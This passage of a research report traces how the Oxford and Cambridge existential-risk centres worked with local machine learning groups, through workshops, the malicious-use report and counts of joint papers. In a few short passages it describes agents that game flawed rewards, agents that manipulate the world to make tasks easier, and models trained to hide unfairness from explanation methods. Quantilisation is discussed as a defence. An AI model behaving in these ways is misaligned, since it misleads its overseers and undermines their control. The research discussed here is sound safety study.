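A model's abilities can then help explain its failures. In the paper's example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because its second ability is 2 and the task requires 4. Improving its other abilities would not help, because they are already sufficient.

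One of the two remaining rubrics rates a question's volume, because test designers can make a question harder just by making it longer. A model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), even though each sum is no harder. The other rubric rates how unusual the question is, since a model may have seen common questions in training.

Zhou and colleagues found that many popular tests did not measure only what their designers claimed, or lacked questions at some levels of difficulty. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Training models to reason step by step improved their logic and mathematics, as expected, and also their understanding of other minds. The researchers used the scores to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. Their predictions separated successes from failures about as well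 as the best existing methods on familiar kinds of question, and better on new tasks and new tests.

The old objection about animal tests applies here, because most of the scales come from human psychology. The researchers dropped some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, as uninformative about machines. Five people also scored a sample of questions and agreed on consensus scores, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. This shows that people and GPT-4o apply the rubrics in much the same way, but not that the rubrics describe real abilities of a language model. The successful predictions are better evidence of that, since arbitrary scores would not predict anything. Some of the scales are still hard to tell apart. For instance, scores for forming new concepts correlated closely with those for at least two other abilities.

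*Nature* published the final version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Other researchers had already begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses 16 of them to select smaller sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper. Zhou and colleagues suggested adding scales for propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. These would matter more for safety, and Hernández-Orallo has since given talks on propensities.

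### Where the computer scientists came from

Few of the computer scientists behind this work came from a Cambridge department.

| Researcher | Home institution | Tie to a centre |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret, Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London | CFI |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Universitat Politècnica de València | CFI, and joint leader of a CSER project |
| Lexin Zhou | Universitat Politècnica de València | CFI by 2025 |
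| Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Wout Schellaert | Universitat Politècnica de València | None listed |
| John Burden | University of York, until he joined CSER | CSER, later CFI |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | CFI | CFI |

The Cambridge members of the Animal-AI team were Lucy Cheke, a psychologist, and Marta Halina, a philosopher of science. Imperial was involved because it was one of CFI's original partners, and Shanahan led Imperial's part of the centre. By 2022 he, Crosby and Beyret all worked for DeepMind.

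Valencia was not an original partner, and Hernández-Orallo seems to have been its main connection. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a study of how different kinds of general AI might be dangerous, according to CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*. They also helped edit the proceedings of the safety workshop where Hernández-Orallo's paper with Burden appeared. Burden was then at York, where he took his doctorate, and CSER's *John Burden* now lists him as a former senior research associate. The centres could evidently attract technical people, though mostly from outside Cambridge.

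The Animal-AI competition was technical but not joint work by this report's definition, because nobody on the team belonged to a machine learning group at Oxford or Cambridge. The same is true of Burden and Hernández-Orallo's paper. The paper on general scales had 25 authors, including some at CFI and Katherine Collins, who was in Cambridge's engineering department. If Collins belonged to the department's machine learning group, the paper is both joint and technical. None of the four papers from Weller's and Krueger's circle clearly meets both criteria.

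## Workshops and conference programmes

CSER helped to organise the workshop where Burden and Hernández-Orallo presented their measures of capability, generality and control. It was one of at least eight meetings on AI that the three centres ran or helped to run between 2011 and 2021. Some took place in Oxford, and others were part of the large conferences where AI researchers publish. Such meetings let a centre work with technical people it could not afford to hire.

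### FHI's meetings in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute held its first AI conference, Winter Intelligence, over a long weekend in January 2011. The institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes it as a bridge between philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis spoke there, and participants passed around an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, according to Sandberg.

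The conference's clearest written product was a forecasting poll of its participants, not technical work. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* gives a median of 2050 for the 50% chance, with the middle half of answers between 2040 and 2080. People who spend a weekend discussing machine intelligence probably take the prospect more seriously than most, so the poll is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

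In December 2012, Oxford hosted AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person). The series aimed to return AI research to its original goal of human-level intelligence, according to PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*. FHI and the programme that had brought Frey and Osborne together added two days on risks and impacts, which the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* lists as the second part of the conference. The series defined itself in opposition to mainstream AI research, so it was probably not the best place to meet Oxford's machine learning groups.

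FHI hosted Philosophy and Theory of AI the following September. Stuart Russell gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. Sandberg gives much of the credit for these conferences to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who joined FHI through the programme on future technology.

None of the speakers Sandberg names came from a machine learning group at Oxford or Cambridge. The meetings may have been more useful for making contacts elsewhere. FHI was meeting DeepMind's researchers every week by 2016, and Russell went on to lead CFI's branch at Berkeley. But the first joint paper on off switches came five years after Hassabis's talk, and much else could have brought FHI and DeepMind together in that time.

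### An evening at NIPS

In December 2015, machine learning researchers from the two universities took the subject to NIPS (now NeurIPS), a conference in their own field. Osborne, Weller and Shanahan organised a six-hour symposium there called "Algorithms Among Us" (NeurIPS, *Algorithms Among Us*). The conference committee chose it as one of three symposia that year, and the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored it (Conn 2015, *NIPS Symposium 2015*).

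The organisers were partly concerned about their field's reputation. In their announcement, on CSER's *NIPS 2015* page, they warned that machine learning researchers had to take part in public debate or become its victims, as they thought had happened in genetic engineering. They also promised to give particular attention to technical research that could help with the problems under discussion.

Osborne chaired a panel on near-term issues such as law and employment. Shanahan chaired one on whether, how and when human-level AI would arrive, with Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, DeepMind's Shane Legg and Tom Dietterich. After dinner, Bostrom gave a talk, and Weller then chaired a discussion between Bostrom, LeCun, Ng, Legg and others about which research was worth starting immediately. Percy Liang's talk, "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", was about a technical problem. The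 programme lists only talks and panels, with no contributed papers.

The symposium was therefore a joint event without technical output, though it may have helped Weller and Shanahan work with Bostrom's circle. Both later worked for CFI, but CFI won its grant in the same month as the symposium, so the proposal must have come before it.

### Safe machine learning at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop called *Safe Machine Learning* in 2019. The workshop divided safety into three parts: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). The organisers wanted to bring together people working on present-day problems and people working on long-term ones.

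Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind co-organised the Safe ML workshop at ICLR, which about 100 people attended (Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*). Of the 35 accepted papers, only five were about long-term safety, while 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. One panel connected the two subjects, since an agent that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function. However, there was also a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for long-term ones.

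FHI researchers contributed to two of the five long-term papers. One was the study of agents and lava by Kenton and colleagues. In the other, Ryan Carey tested quantilisation, a way of limiting how hard an agent pursues a reward that may be flawed. Instead of always picking the action with the highest expected reward, a quantilising agent starts with a policy that is thought to be fairly safe, such as an imitation of what people do, and chooses at random among the best-scoring fraction q of the actions that this policy might take. For any action a,

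P(quantilising agent takes a) ≤ P(original policy takes a) / q

To take invented numbers, suppose people stumble on a harmful way of gaming the reward once in 1,000 attempts, and q is 10%. The quantilising agent will use it at most once in 100 attempts, whereas an ordinary agent that has discovered it may use it every time. Carey altered three standard test environments, including a pinball game, so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. Krakovna reports that in all three the quantilising agent earned more true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that only imitated.

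Carey's paper is technical, but he was its sole author and worked at FHI, so it is not joint work. The paper by Kenton and colleagues is both technical and joint, but Evans and OATML had done the research before the workshop accepted it. The workshop gave them an audience and a reason to finish the paper.

David Krueger also presented a paper there, two years before moving to Cambridge. It showed that some agents have an incentive to make their task easier by changing the world. For instance, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early to make the answer more predictable.

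### CSER's part in SafeAI and AISafety

CSER's main contribution to technical conferences was a pair of annual workshops, SafeAI at the AAAI conference and AISafety at IJCAI. Both conferences cover all of AI, not just machine learning. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped edit the proceedings of SafeAI from 2019 to 2021 and of AISafety in 2019, and CSER sponsored the 2019 AISafety workshop. The purpose was to "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019).

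*The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) lists only one organiser from Oxford or Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh. The others came from places such as Valencia, Liverpool, York, the French research institute CEA and the defence company Lockheed Martin. At least two people reviewed each of the 44 submissions, and the workshop accepted 13 full papers, one talk and 11 posters, or 57% of the total.

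The table gives the number of contributions in five workshop programmes and the number with an identifiable Oxford or Cambridge author. The true Oxford and Cambridge numbers may be higher, because most of the lists give names but not universities.

| Workshop | Contributions | From Oxford or Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | 35 | 2 |
| SafeAI, AAAI 2019 | 22 | 1 |
| AISafety, IJCAI 2019 | 21 | 0 |
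| SafeAI, AAAI 2020 | 24 | 3 |
| SafeAI, AAAI 2021 | 25 | 3 |

That makes at least nine out of 127, or about 7%, a respectable share for two universities in an international field, but few of the nine connected a centre with a machine learning group. In 2019 Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a survey of safety-relevant characteristics of AI with two researchers from Valencia, according to *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) in the dblp bibliography. In 2021 one paper came from Oxford computer scientists with no evident tie to a centre, and Joar Skalse co-wrote another.

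The 2020 programme is harder to classify. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* (2020) lists a paper by Carey and Vojtěch Kovařík on when a debate between AI systems rewards telling the truth, and two papers co-authored by Weller. One of Weller's papers, with Umang Bhatt and others, is about training models so that several explanation methods all fail to reveal their unfairness. The paper is clearly technical and bears directly on CFI's work on transparency. Weller and Bhatt both have ties to CFI and the university, so it is a better candidate for joint technical work than their interviews about explanations. But the work did not depend on a workshop to connect the centre and the department.

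In one case, a workshop may have led to research. At SafeAI 2020, Burden and Hernández-Orallo called for experiments on their proposed measures. In the same programme, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley presented SafeLife, an environment for testing whether agents cause unwanted side effects. A year later, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a paper at SafeAI reporting experiments in SafeLife. They could have come across the environment elsewhere, but the sequence is what one would expect if they had found it at the workshop. The collaboration was between Cambridge and Valencia, however, and did not involve a Cambridge machine learning group.

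Ó hÉigeartaigh was no longer among the editors of AISafety by 2022, according to dblp's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (2022).

### The workshop on malicious use

The best-documented meeting was "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which all three centres (FHI, CSER and CFI) organised in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. The meeting led to a long report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018).

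The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, focusing on risks that had received little attention. Participants then split into groups to imagine attacks and then consider defences. A smaller group returned the next day, agreed that the subject needed a research agenda, and voted on which defences seemed both useful and achievable. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may share what they heard but not reveal who said it. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the notes and further research, then sent it to all participants and other experts.

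Of the 36 participants, 11 belonged to FHI or CSER, and seven came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft. Only two, the Cambridge computer security specialist Ross Anderson and Andrew Trask of Oxford, appear to have come from the technical side of the two universities. The other Oxford participants included specialists in international security. The centres evidently drew people from leading companies to Oxford, but hardly anyone from the nearby machine learning groups.

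Brundage and colleagues considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, allow new ones, and change the typical attack. For example, a criminal who wants to trick people into revealing passwords can send a crude message to thousands or spend hours tailoring one to a single victim. AI could tailor messages to thousands of victims. They also considered physical attacks, such as crashing self-driving cars, and political ones, such as fake videos and automated propaganda.

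They made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
2. AI researchers should take seriously that their work can be used for harm, let this influence what they study, and contact the relevant people when they foresee a harmful use.
3. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security.
4. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

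Participants had worried that two problems would reinforce each other. Policymakers who did not understand AI might regulate it badly, and researchers might avoid the subject for fear that an association with crime would damage their field or bring premature regulation. If the researchers stayed away, policymakers would understand even less. The first two recommendations were meant to prevent this.

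The most contentious advice to researchers concerned openness. Machine learning researchers usually published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some work, such as software that imitates a particular person's voice, should go through a risk assessment before publication. Using downloaded code and a trained model takes far less skill than reproducing the result from a vague description. Publishing less therefore hinders criminals, but it also hinders other researchers. One compromise was to let customers use a system over the internet without letting them download it. The companies with the strongest models now sell them mainly in this way.

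### How much of it was technical

An appendix covers technical questions in more detail. One is whether a chip could prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it unless the original was deleted, which would control the number of copies. Another is whether "red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could discover most of the serious flaws in an AI system or whether there are too many ways to attack it.

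Participants were sceptical about formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof. The number of situations a complex system can be in grows too quickly for a proof to cover them all, and it is often hard to write down what the system should do. Brundage and colleagues replied that researchers could still verify parts of a system, such as its hardware, or prove that no adversarial example exists within a certain range of inputs. Alessandro Abate, who works on formal verification in Oxford, might have argued for this too, but he is not on the list of participants.

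The report raises good technical questions but leaves them open, so it is not technical output. None of its 26 authors gave a machine learning group at Oxford or Cambridge as an affiliation. Eleven listed FHI or CSER, and most of the others worked at companies, charities, think tanks or other universities. The workshop counts as a joint event if Trask belonged to a machine learning group at the time. The report was more successful as an attempt to set an agenda, since red teaming and restrictions on access have both become normal practice among leading developers.

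### Respectability or a substitute for research

Sandberg thinks FHI's presence at AI conferences helped establish technical AI safety as a credible field. This is plausible because a sceptical researcher may take the subject more seriously after hearing LeCun and Legg discuss it, and a doctoral student can more easily justify working on it for a year if a peer-reviewed workshop will publish the result.

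Sharing a stage with Bostrom did not commit anyone to his views, and Sandberg was assessing his own institute's work. AI also improved very quickly in these years, which gave researchers a reason to take safety seriously whether or not they had attended a workshop. "Safety" was a broad label, and most of the ICLR papers were about near-term problems that many people already studied. The workshop may therefore have made the word respectable without doing as much for concern about existential risk.

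The opposing view is that the centres organised meetings instead of doing research. FHI's three early conferences produced a poll and some useful contacts, and the 2017 workshop led to a list of questions for other people to answer. A small centre can show its funders proceedings and panels, whereas an experiment may take a year and fail.

The meetings themselves took little time, however. Even if all 36 people had stayed for both days in 2017, the workshop would have taken 72 working days, only 22 of them from members of FHI and CSER. Writing the report must have taken much longer. But Owain Evans helped write it and still published *Trial without Error* in the same period, and there is little reason to think that an executive director such as Ó hÉigeartaigh would otherwise have done technical research. The workshops rarely led to technical research, but the case that they displaced it is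 weaker.

Better evidence could settle much of this. To test the claim about respectability, someone could compare the later publications of researchers who attended "Algorithms Among Us" with those of similar researchers who chose another symposium that year. If the first group turned to safety no more often, the event probably changed few minds. The best evidence on displacement would be the centres' records of staff time and spending, which would show whether technical projects stalled while their members were organising events. Researchers who wrote joint papers could also say where they met.

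The AISafety workshop received only 11 submissions in 2024 and accepted eight. Researchers may have lost interest, or they may no longer need a special workshop because the main conferences now accept their papers. Checking where earlier contributors publish today would help to distinguish these explanations.

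## How much technical work the ties produced

The cases so far show that the centres and the machine learning groups produced joint technical papers, but not how often. No available dataset counts these papers. The closest sources are a database of AI safety papers and a series of yearly reviews, both made to help donors.

### A database built around organisations

The database, compiled in 2020, covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its two compilers aimed to include nearly all the papers, books and reports that 17 organisations, including FHI, CSER, CFI, DeepMind and OpenAI, produced from 2016 to 2020. They collected about 360 items from these organisations.

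The compilers included a paper only if it was motivated by the problem of making such AI safe and other researchers could learn something about that problem from it. They left out anything that someone would probably have written without that concern, such as most work on self-driving cars. They did not require peer review.

They then divided the papers into technical safety, which concerns how to design and understand AI systems, and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance and policy. Their technical category is broader than the earlier definition of technical output because it includes review articles and some philosophy of decision-making.

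The compilers found 73 technical papers from these 17 organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. FHI was one of the four largest contributors, with DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Output fell at all four in 2020, and the compilers could not explain why. The pandemic is an obvious possible explanation, but meta safety papers did not decline. Some 2020 papers may have been added to the organisations' own lists too late to be counted. The fall was much smaller, from 92 to 82, when the compilers included papers from elsewhere.

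FHI had by far the most citations for meta safety and a respectable number for technical safety. CSER came third for meta safety. This fits the earlier description of CSER as mainly a policy and strategy centre, but citations are a poor measure of quality. At best they show how much people discuss a paper, and papers that also interest researchers outside AI safety have a much larger audience.

The compilers also made a table showing how often the 17 organisations worked with one another. It leaves out university departments, so the study of agents and lava by FHI and OATML would appear to be FHI's work alone. The same omission affects the scoring, which split each paper's credit equally among its listed organisations. FHI would get full credit for a paper with OATML but only half for a paper with DeepMind.

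A machine learning researcher complained that this approach favoured organisations over individuals. Dan Hendrycks was first author of two papers in the same year, and the compilers had listed the one with DeepMind co-authors but not the other, which had four times as many citations. They agreed that they favoured safety organisations, partly because those organisations answered their emails. They also thought both papers were borderline, since people might have written them without any concern about transformative AI. The database therefore provides little evidence of what the Oxford and Cambridge departments did by themselves.

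### Counting papers in five yearly reviews

The yearly reviews are more useful for finding joint work because they describe papers one by one. A pseudonymous analyst began writing them in 2016 to help donors compare safety organisations. The count below covers the reviews from 2017 to 2021 and includes every paper described under FHI's or CSER's own heading that meets the earlier definition of technical output. It leaves out forecasts, research agendas and purely philosophical arguments. These 18 papers qualify:

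- 2017: Saunders and colleagues on human oversight of Atari agents, and two papers from CSER on the mathematics of decision theory, one by Liu and one by Gaifman and Liu.
- 2018: Armstrong and O'Rourke on making agents indifferent to chosen events, the same pair on safe question-answering systems, Armstrong and Mindermann on why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, and Schulze and Evans on learning when it is costly to observe rewards.
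- 2019: Carey on quantilisation, and Kenton and colleagues on lava.
- 2020: Kovařík and Carey on debate, Carey and colleagues on incentives, Armstrong and colleagues on learning a reward function, two papers by Cohen and Hutter on exploration and caution, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo on capability, generality and control.
- 2021: Cohen and colleagues on imitation, Lin and colleagues on truthfulness, and Hammond and colleagues on games.

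The strict rule uses the earlier definition of joint work but requires a different person from each side. The loose rule also accepts an unpaid affiliation with a centre, lets one person represent both sides, and counts doubtful cases as joint work.

| Review | FHI items described | Technical | CSER items described | Technical | Joint and technical, strict | Joint and technical, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
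| 2017 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 23 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2021 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 15 | 37 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Only the lava study meets the strict rule. The loose rule adds the paper by Hammond and colleagues, because Hammond was an FHI affiliate, and the paper by Schulze and Evans, because the review does not give Schulze's department. The other four are the three papers by Cohen and his co-authors and the 2020 paper on incentives by Carey and colleagues. Cohen and Carey each had a tie to FHI and a doctoral place in an Oxford department.

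About 31% of the FHI items are technical, compared with 8% of CSER's. Even CSER's three technical items are doubtful. The reviewer found that neither of the 2017 papers listed CSER as an affiliation or funder, and thought that Burden had not yet started there when he wrote the 2020 paper.

The reviews certainly miss some work. They cover what one busy person found relevant, and the 2017 review includes little about FHI because FHI asked to be left out. The count also omits papers listed under other headings, including CFI's, even if FHI contributed to them. One such paper, from 2019, is about how a trained system may come to pursue goals of its own. It had an author from FHI, but the reviewer listed it under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

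### Joint papers outside the reviews

Ten more papers from the earlier cases could count as both joint and technical. Some came out after the reviews ended, and others belong to CFI or were listed under a different heading. For example, the 2021 review lists the CoinRun paper on misgeneralised goals under AI Safety Camp.

| Paper | Centre | Meets the strict rule | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | FHI | No | Whether Frey's programme was part of FHI |
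| Robustness of COVID-19 estimates, 2020 | FHI | No | What FHI did beyond starting the project |
| Bhatt, Weller and others on explanations that hide unfairness, 2020 | CFI | Yes | Both men belonged to CFI and the university |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | FHI | No | Carey represents both sides |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2021 | CSER | No | Krueger's tie to CSER |
| Skalse and colleagues, 2022 | CSER | No | Krueger's tie to CSER |
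| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022 | FHI | No | Cohen's status at FHI, and whether the argument is technical |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2023 | FHI | No | What part FHI played |
| *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, 2023 | FHI | Yes | Carey had left FHI the year before |
| Zhou and colleagues on general scales, 2025 | CFI | No | Whether Collins belonged to the machine learning group |

Three papers meet the strict rule and 17 meet the loose one. The loose list is less systematic because it depends on which cases left enough evidence to examine, so more papers probably meet the loose rule.

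Dual appointments account for much of the range. If we exclude papers that rely on someone who belonged to both sides, the strict total falls from three to one, the lava study. Under the loose rule, five of the 17 papers qualify only because Cohen or Carey represents both sides.

A still looser rule would add every technical paper that Ghahramani and Weller wrote while they held posts at CFI. Those could easily outnumber all the rest, but most would reflect the engineering department's normal output more than CFI's work. The loose count therefore includes such papers only if they deal with something the centre was working on. It includes Weller's paper on explanations but not the one on orthogonal matrices.

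### How large was the field?

Three joint papers would be a reasonable result if the field produced a few dozen papers, but a poor one if it produced thousands. Estimates of the size of AI safety research differ enormously because people define it differently.

A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at the main sessions of three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to identify papers about AI safety from their titles and abstracts. The number of such papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

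At the other extreme, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University credits Britain with 2,471 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 4% of the world total. Britain's share of highly cited articles is somewhat higher, at 6% (313 articles). Neither Oxford nor Cambridge is among the ten organisations with the most articles, so neither can have more than the 326 from Microsoft, which ranks tenth.

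ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains why the numbers are so high. ETO tried to capture everything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and trained a machine learning model to find such articles in a very large collection. The model, which sometimes includes articles by mistake, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, only about 2% of all AI research.

Whether the lava study counts depends on which classification is used. It fits the 2020 database well because it came from a listed organisation and was about preventing catastrophes. The conference classification covers only the main sessions, so it would miss the study, which was presented at a workshop. It also puts explanations of AI decisions, one of Weller's subjects, outside its safety category, in a separate one for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. ETO's definition is broad enough to include much of this work.

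The 17 joint papers equal 0.7% of Britain's 2,471 articles, but most of those articles have nothing to do with existential risk, so the figure does not measure the centres and departments' share of British safety research. The nine conference papers of 2019 cannot serve as the total either, because the 2020 database has 73 technical papers from that year.

### Few papers or a fair share?

The 2020 database is the best comparison for the early years because its subject is closest to the centres' interests. It contains 123 technical papers from 2019 and 2020. The yearly reviews include one joint paper from those two years under the strict rule and four under the loose one, or about 0.8% and 3% of that total.

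Three per cent would be a respectable share for links between a few institutions in two cities, given that Britain as a whole has only 4% of ETO's much broader field. But in three of the four papers, Cohen or Carey represents both sides. If joint work requires two people, the case for calling the share respectable is much weaker.

If the field's small size was the main limit, joint work should have increased as the field grew. The table compares the conference classification with the 15 papers from 2019 onwards that meet the loose rule.

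| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Joint technical papers, loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 1 |
| 2020 | 26 | 5 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4 |
| 2022 | 48 | 2 |
| 2023 | 101 | 2 |
| 2024 | 370 | 0 |
| 2025 | 744 | 1 |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 0 |

Joint papers peaked in 2020 and 2021, before most of the field's growth. Some of the later decline may be an artefact, because the count included no yearly reviews after 2021. FHI, the centre with the most technical work, also stopped hiring in 2020 and closed in 2024, so it was shrinking as the field grew quickly. Even so, the field's small size can explain a low number of joint papers only up to about 2022.

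The growth also came mostly from people outside the specialised safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers involved a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Machine learning groups no longer needed to partner with a specialised centre to study safety, so later joint papers are a poor measure of how much safety research the departments were doing.

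FHI's choice of partners gives a better test for the earlier years because it does not depend on the size of the field. Of the 15 technical papers the reviews list under FHI, six had a co-author from DeepMind, all in 2020 and 2021. Only one of the 15, the lava study, meets the strict rule for joint work with an Oxford or Cambridge group. FHI was therefore able to collaborate on technical work, but did so more often with DeepMind, in London, than with the departments around it.

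The loose rule obscures this difference. Under it, seven papers count as collaborations with a machine learning group and six as collaborations with DeepMind, but five of the seven also had a DeepMind co-author. In the papers by Cohen and Carey, the outside partner was at DeepMind, and the only link to the Oxford department was FHI's own researcher.

These numbers are small, and three of the six DeepMind papers are Cohen's work with Marcus Hutter, who was better known as an academic theorist than as a company researcher. Without those three, DeepMind still has three papers to the university groups' one under the strict rule, but reclassifying a single paper would narrow the gap considerably.

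## Explanations for the small number of ties

The most likely reasons the centres had so few ties to local machine learning groups are university administration, the centres' own aims, scepticism among machine learning researchers, academic incentives, and dependence on a few people.

### A philosophy faculty as employer

Sandberg puts much of the blame on administration. He writes that senior hires from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". A senior computer scientist could have supervised doctoral students, applied for computing grants and brought a research group into contact with FHI. Junior appointments were awkward too. In the early years, academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and wanted candidates whose work they could understand. The university's rules also favoured people with conventional academic careers, which must have excluded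 some good programmers.

Even small grants took FHI a lot of work to receive. One of its administrators invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough (2025) gives a more serious example in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's COVID-19 forecasting, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a second wave. Philanthropists offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. A centre with that problem would also struggle to run large machine learning experiments.

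In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring staff or raising money, apart from occasional exceptions that FHI negotiated. The Faculty already had limited capacity to process appointments, so much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had given in 2018 went unspent. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. According to its closing notice, the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

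The university has said very little about its reasons. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with a general statement that it regularly considered how best to organise research and recognised FHI's contribution. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

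Bostrom had also asked whether the closure was related to a 1996 email in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the email with an apology in January 2023, when he learned that a critic was about to publish it. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that he did not hold racist views. It told him that the email had played no part in the closure. The freeze began about two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain it.

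The case against the Faculty therefore comes mostly from people who worked at FHI, but several also criticised FHI. Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough mentions some trivial offences, such as staff using Gmail instead of Outlook, and FHI forgetting to cancel a visitor's SIM card, which left the Faculty to pay the bill.

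Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom that criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

FHI's growth may have made all this worse. In remarks quoted in the online discussion *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". One commenter blamed the rapid hiring of junior people for the governance team and the scholars programme, which the university supposedly disliked. Another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the explanation.

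The Faculty was not hostile to every institute of this kind. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studies very large questions, was still operating there when Ough wrote, and he describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely new staff. But both suit a philosophy department, so neither shows that FHI could have hired a professor of machine learning.

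The administrative explanation accounts less well for the missing papers. Two people in different departments can write a paper together without a new appointment, as FHI and OATML did with their study of agents and lava. FHI had produced very few joint technical papers in the fifteen years before the freeze, so the freeze cannot explain that earlier shortage. Cambridge also had few such papers, although CSER and CFI had no comparable freeze.

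FHI's attempts to save itself suggest that it was not especially close to the machine learning departments. According to Ough, its senior staff discussed joining a college, leaving the university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. He does not list computer science or engineering among the options.

### What the centres set out to do

FHI never intended to become a machine learning laboratory. Sandberg describes its usual method as finding a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, attracting others to it and then moving on. FHI tried to work where it could contribute most. By 2018, technical safety had well-funded teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley, so by its own standards FHI had good reason to work elsewhere. It expanded most in governance, and later began a programme on whether AI systems could have moral status.

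The aims of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) fit this explanation even better, since CSER publicly named the same three organisations as the leaders in technical safety. But CSER also states on that page that its research has addressed technical questions, and its list of papers supports this. John Burden co-wrote one on designing a safe machine learning system for treating sepsis. Another, by Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, proposes a measure of generality for both animals and machines. A third examines how general-purpose a language model is when ordinary people write its prompts.

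The centres' aims can explain why most of their output was not technical, but not why their technical researchers chose the partners they did. FHI's interest in governance gave it no reason to prefer a co-author in London to one in Oxford for its papers on agents' incentives. Burden's and Hernández-Orallo's collaborators likewise came mostly from York and Valencia. The explanation also fits CFI poorly, because CFI planned technical work from the beginning and had a professor of machine learning as deputy director.

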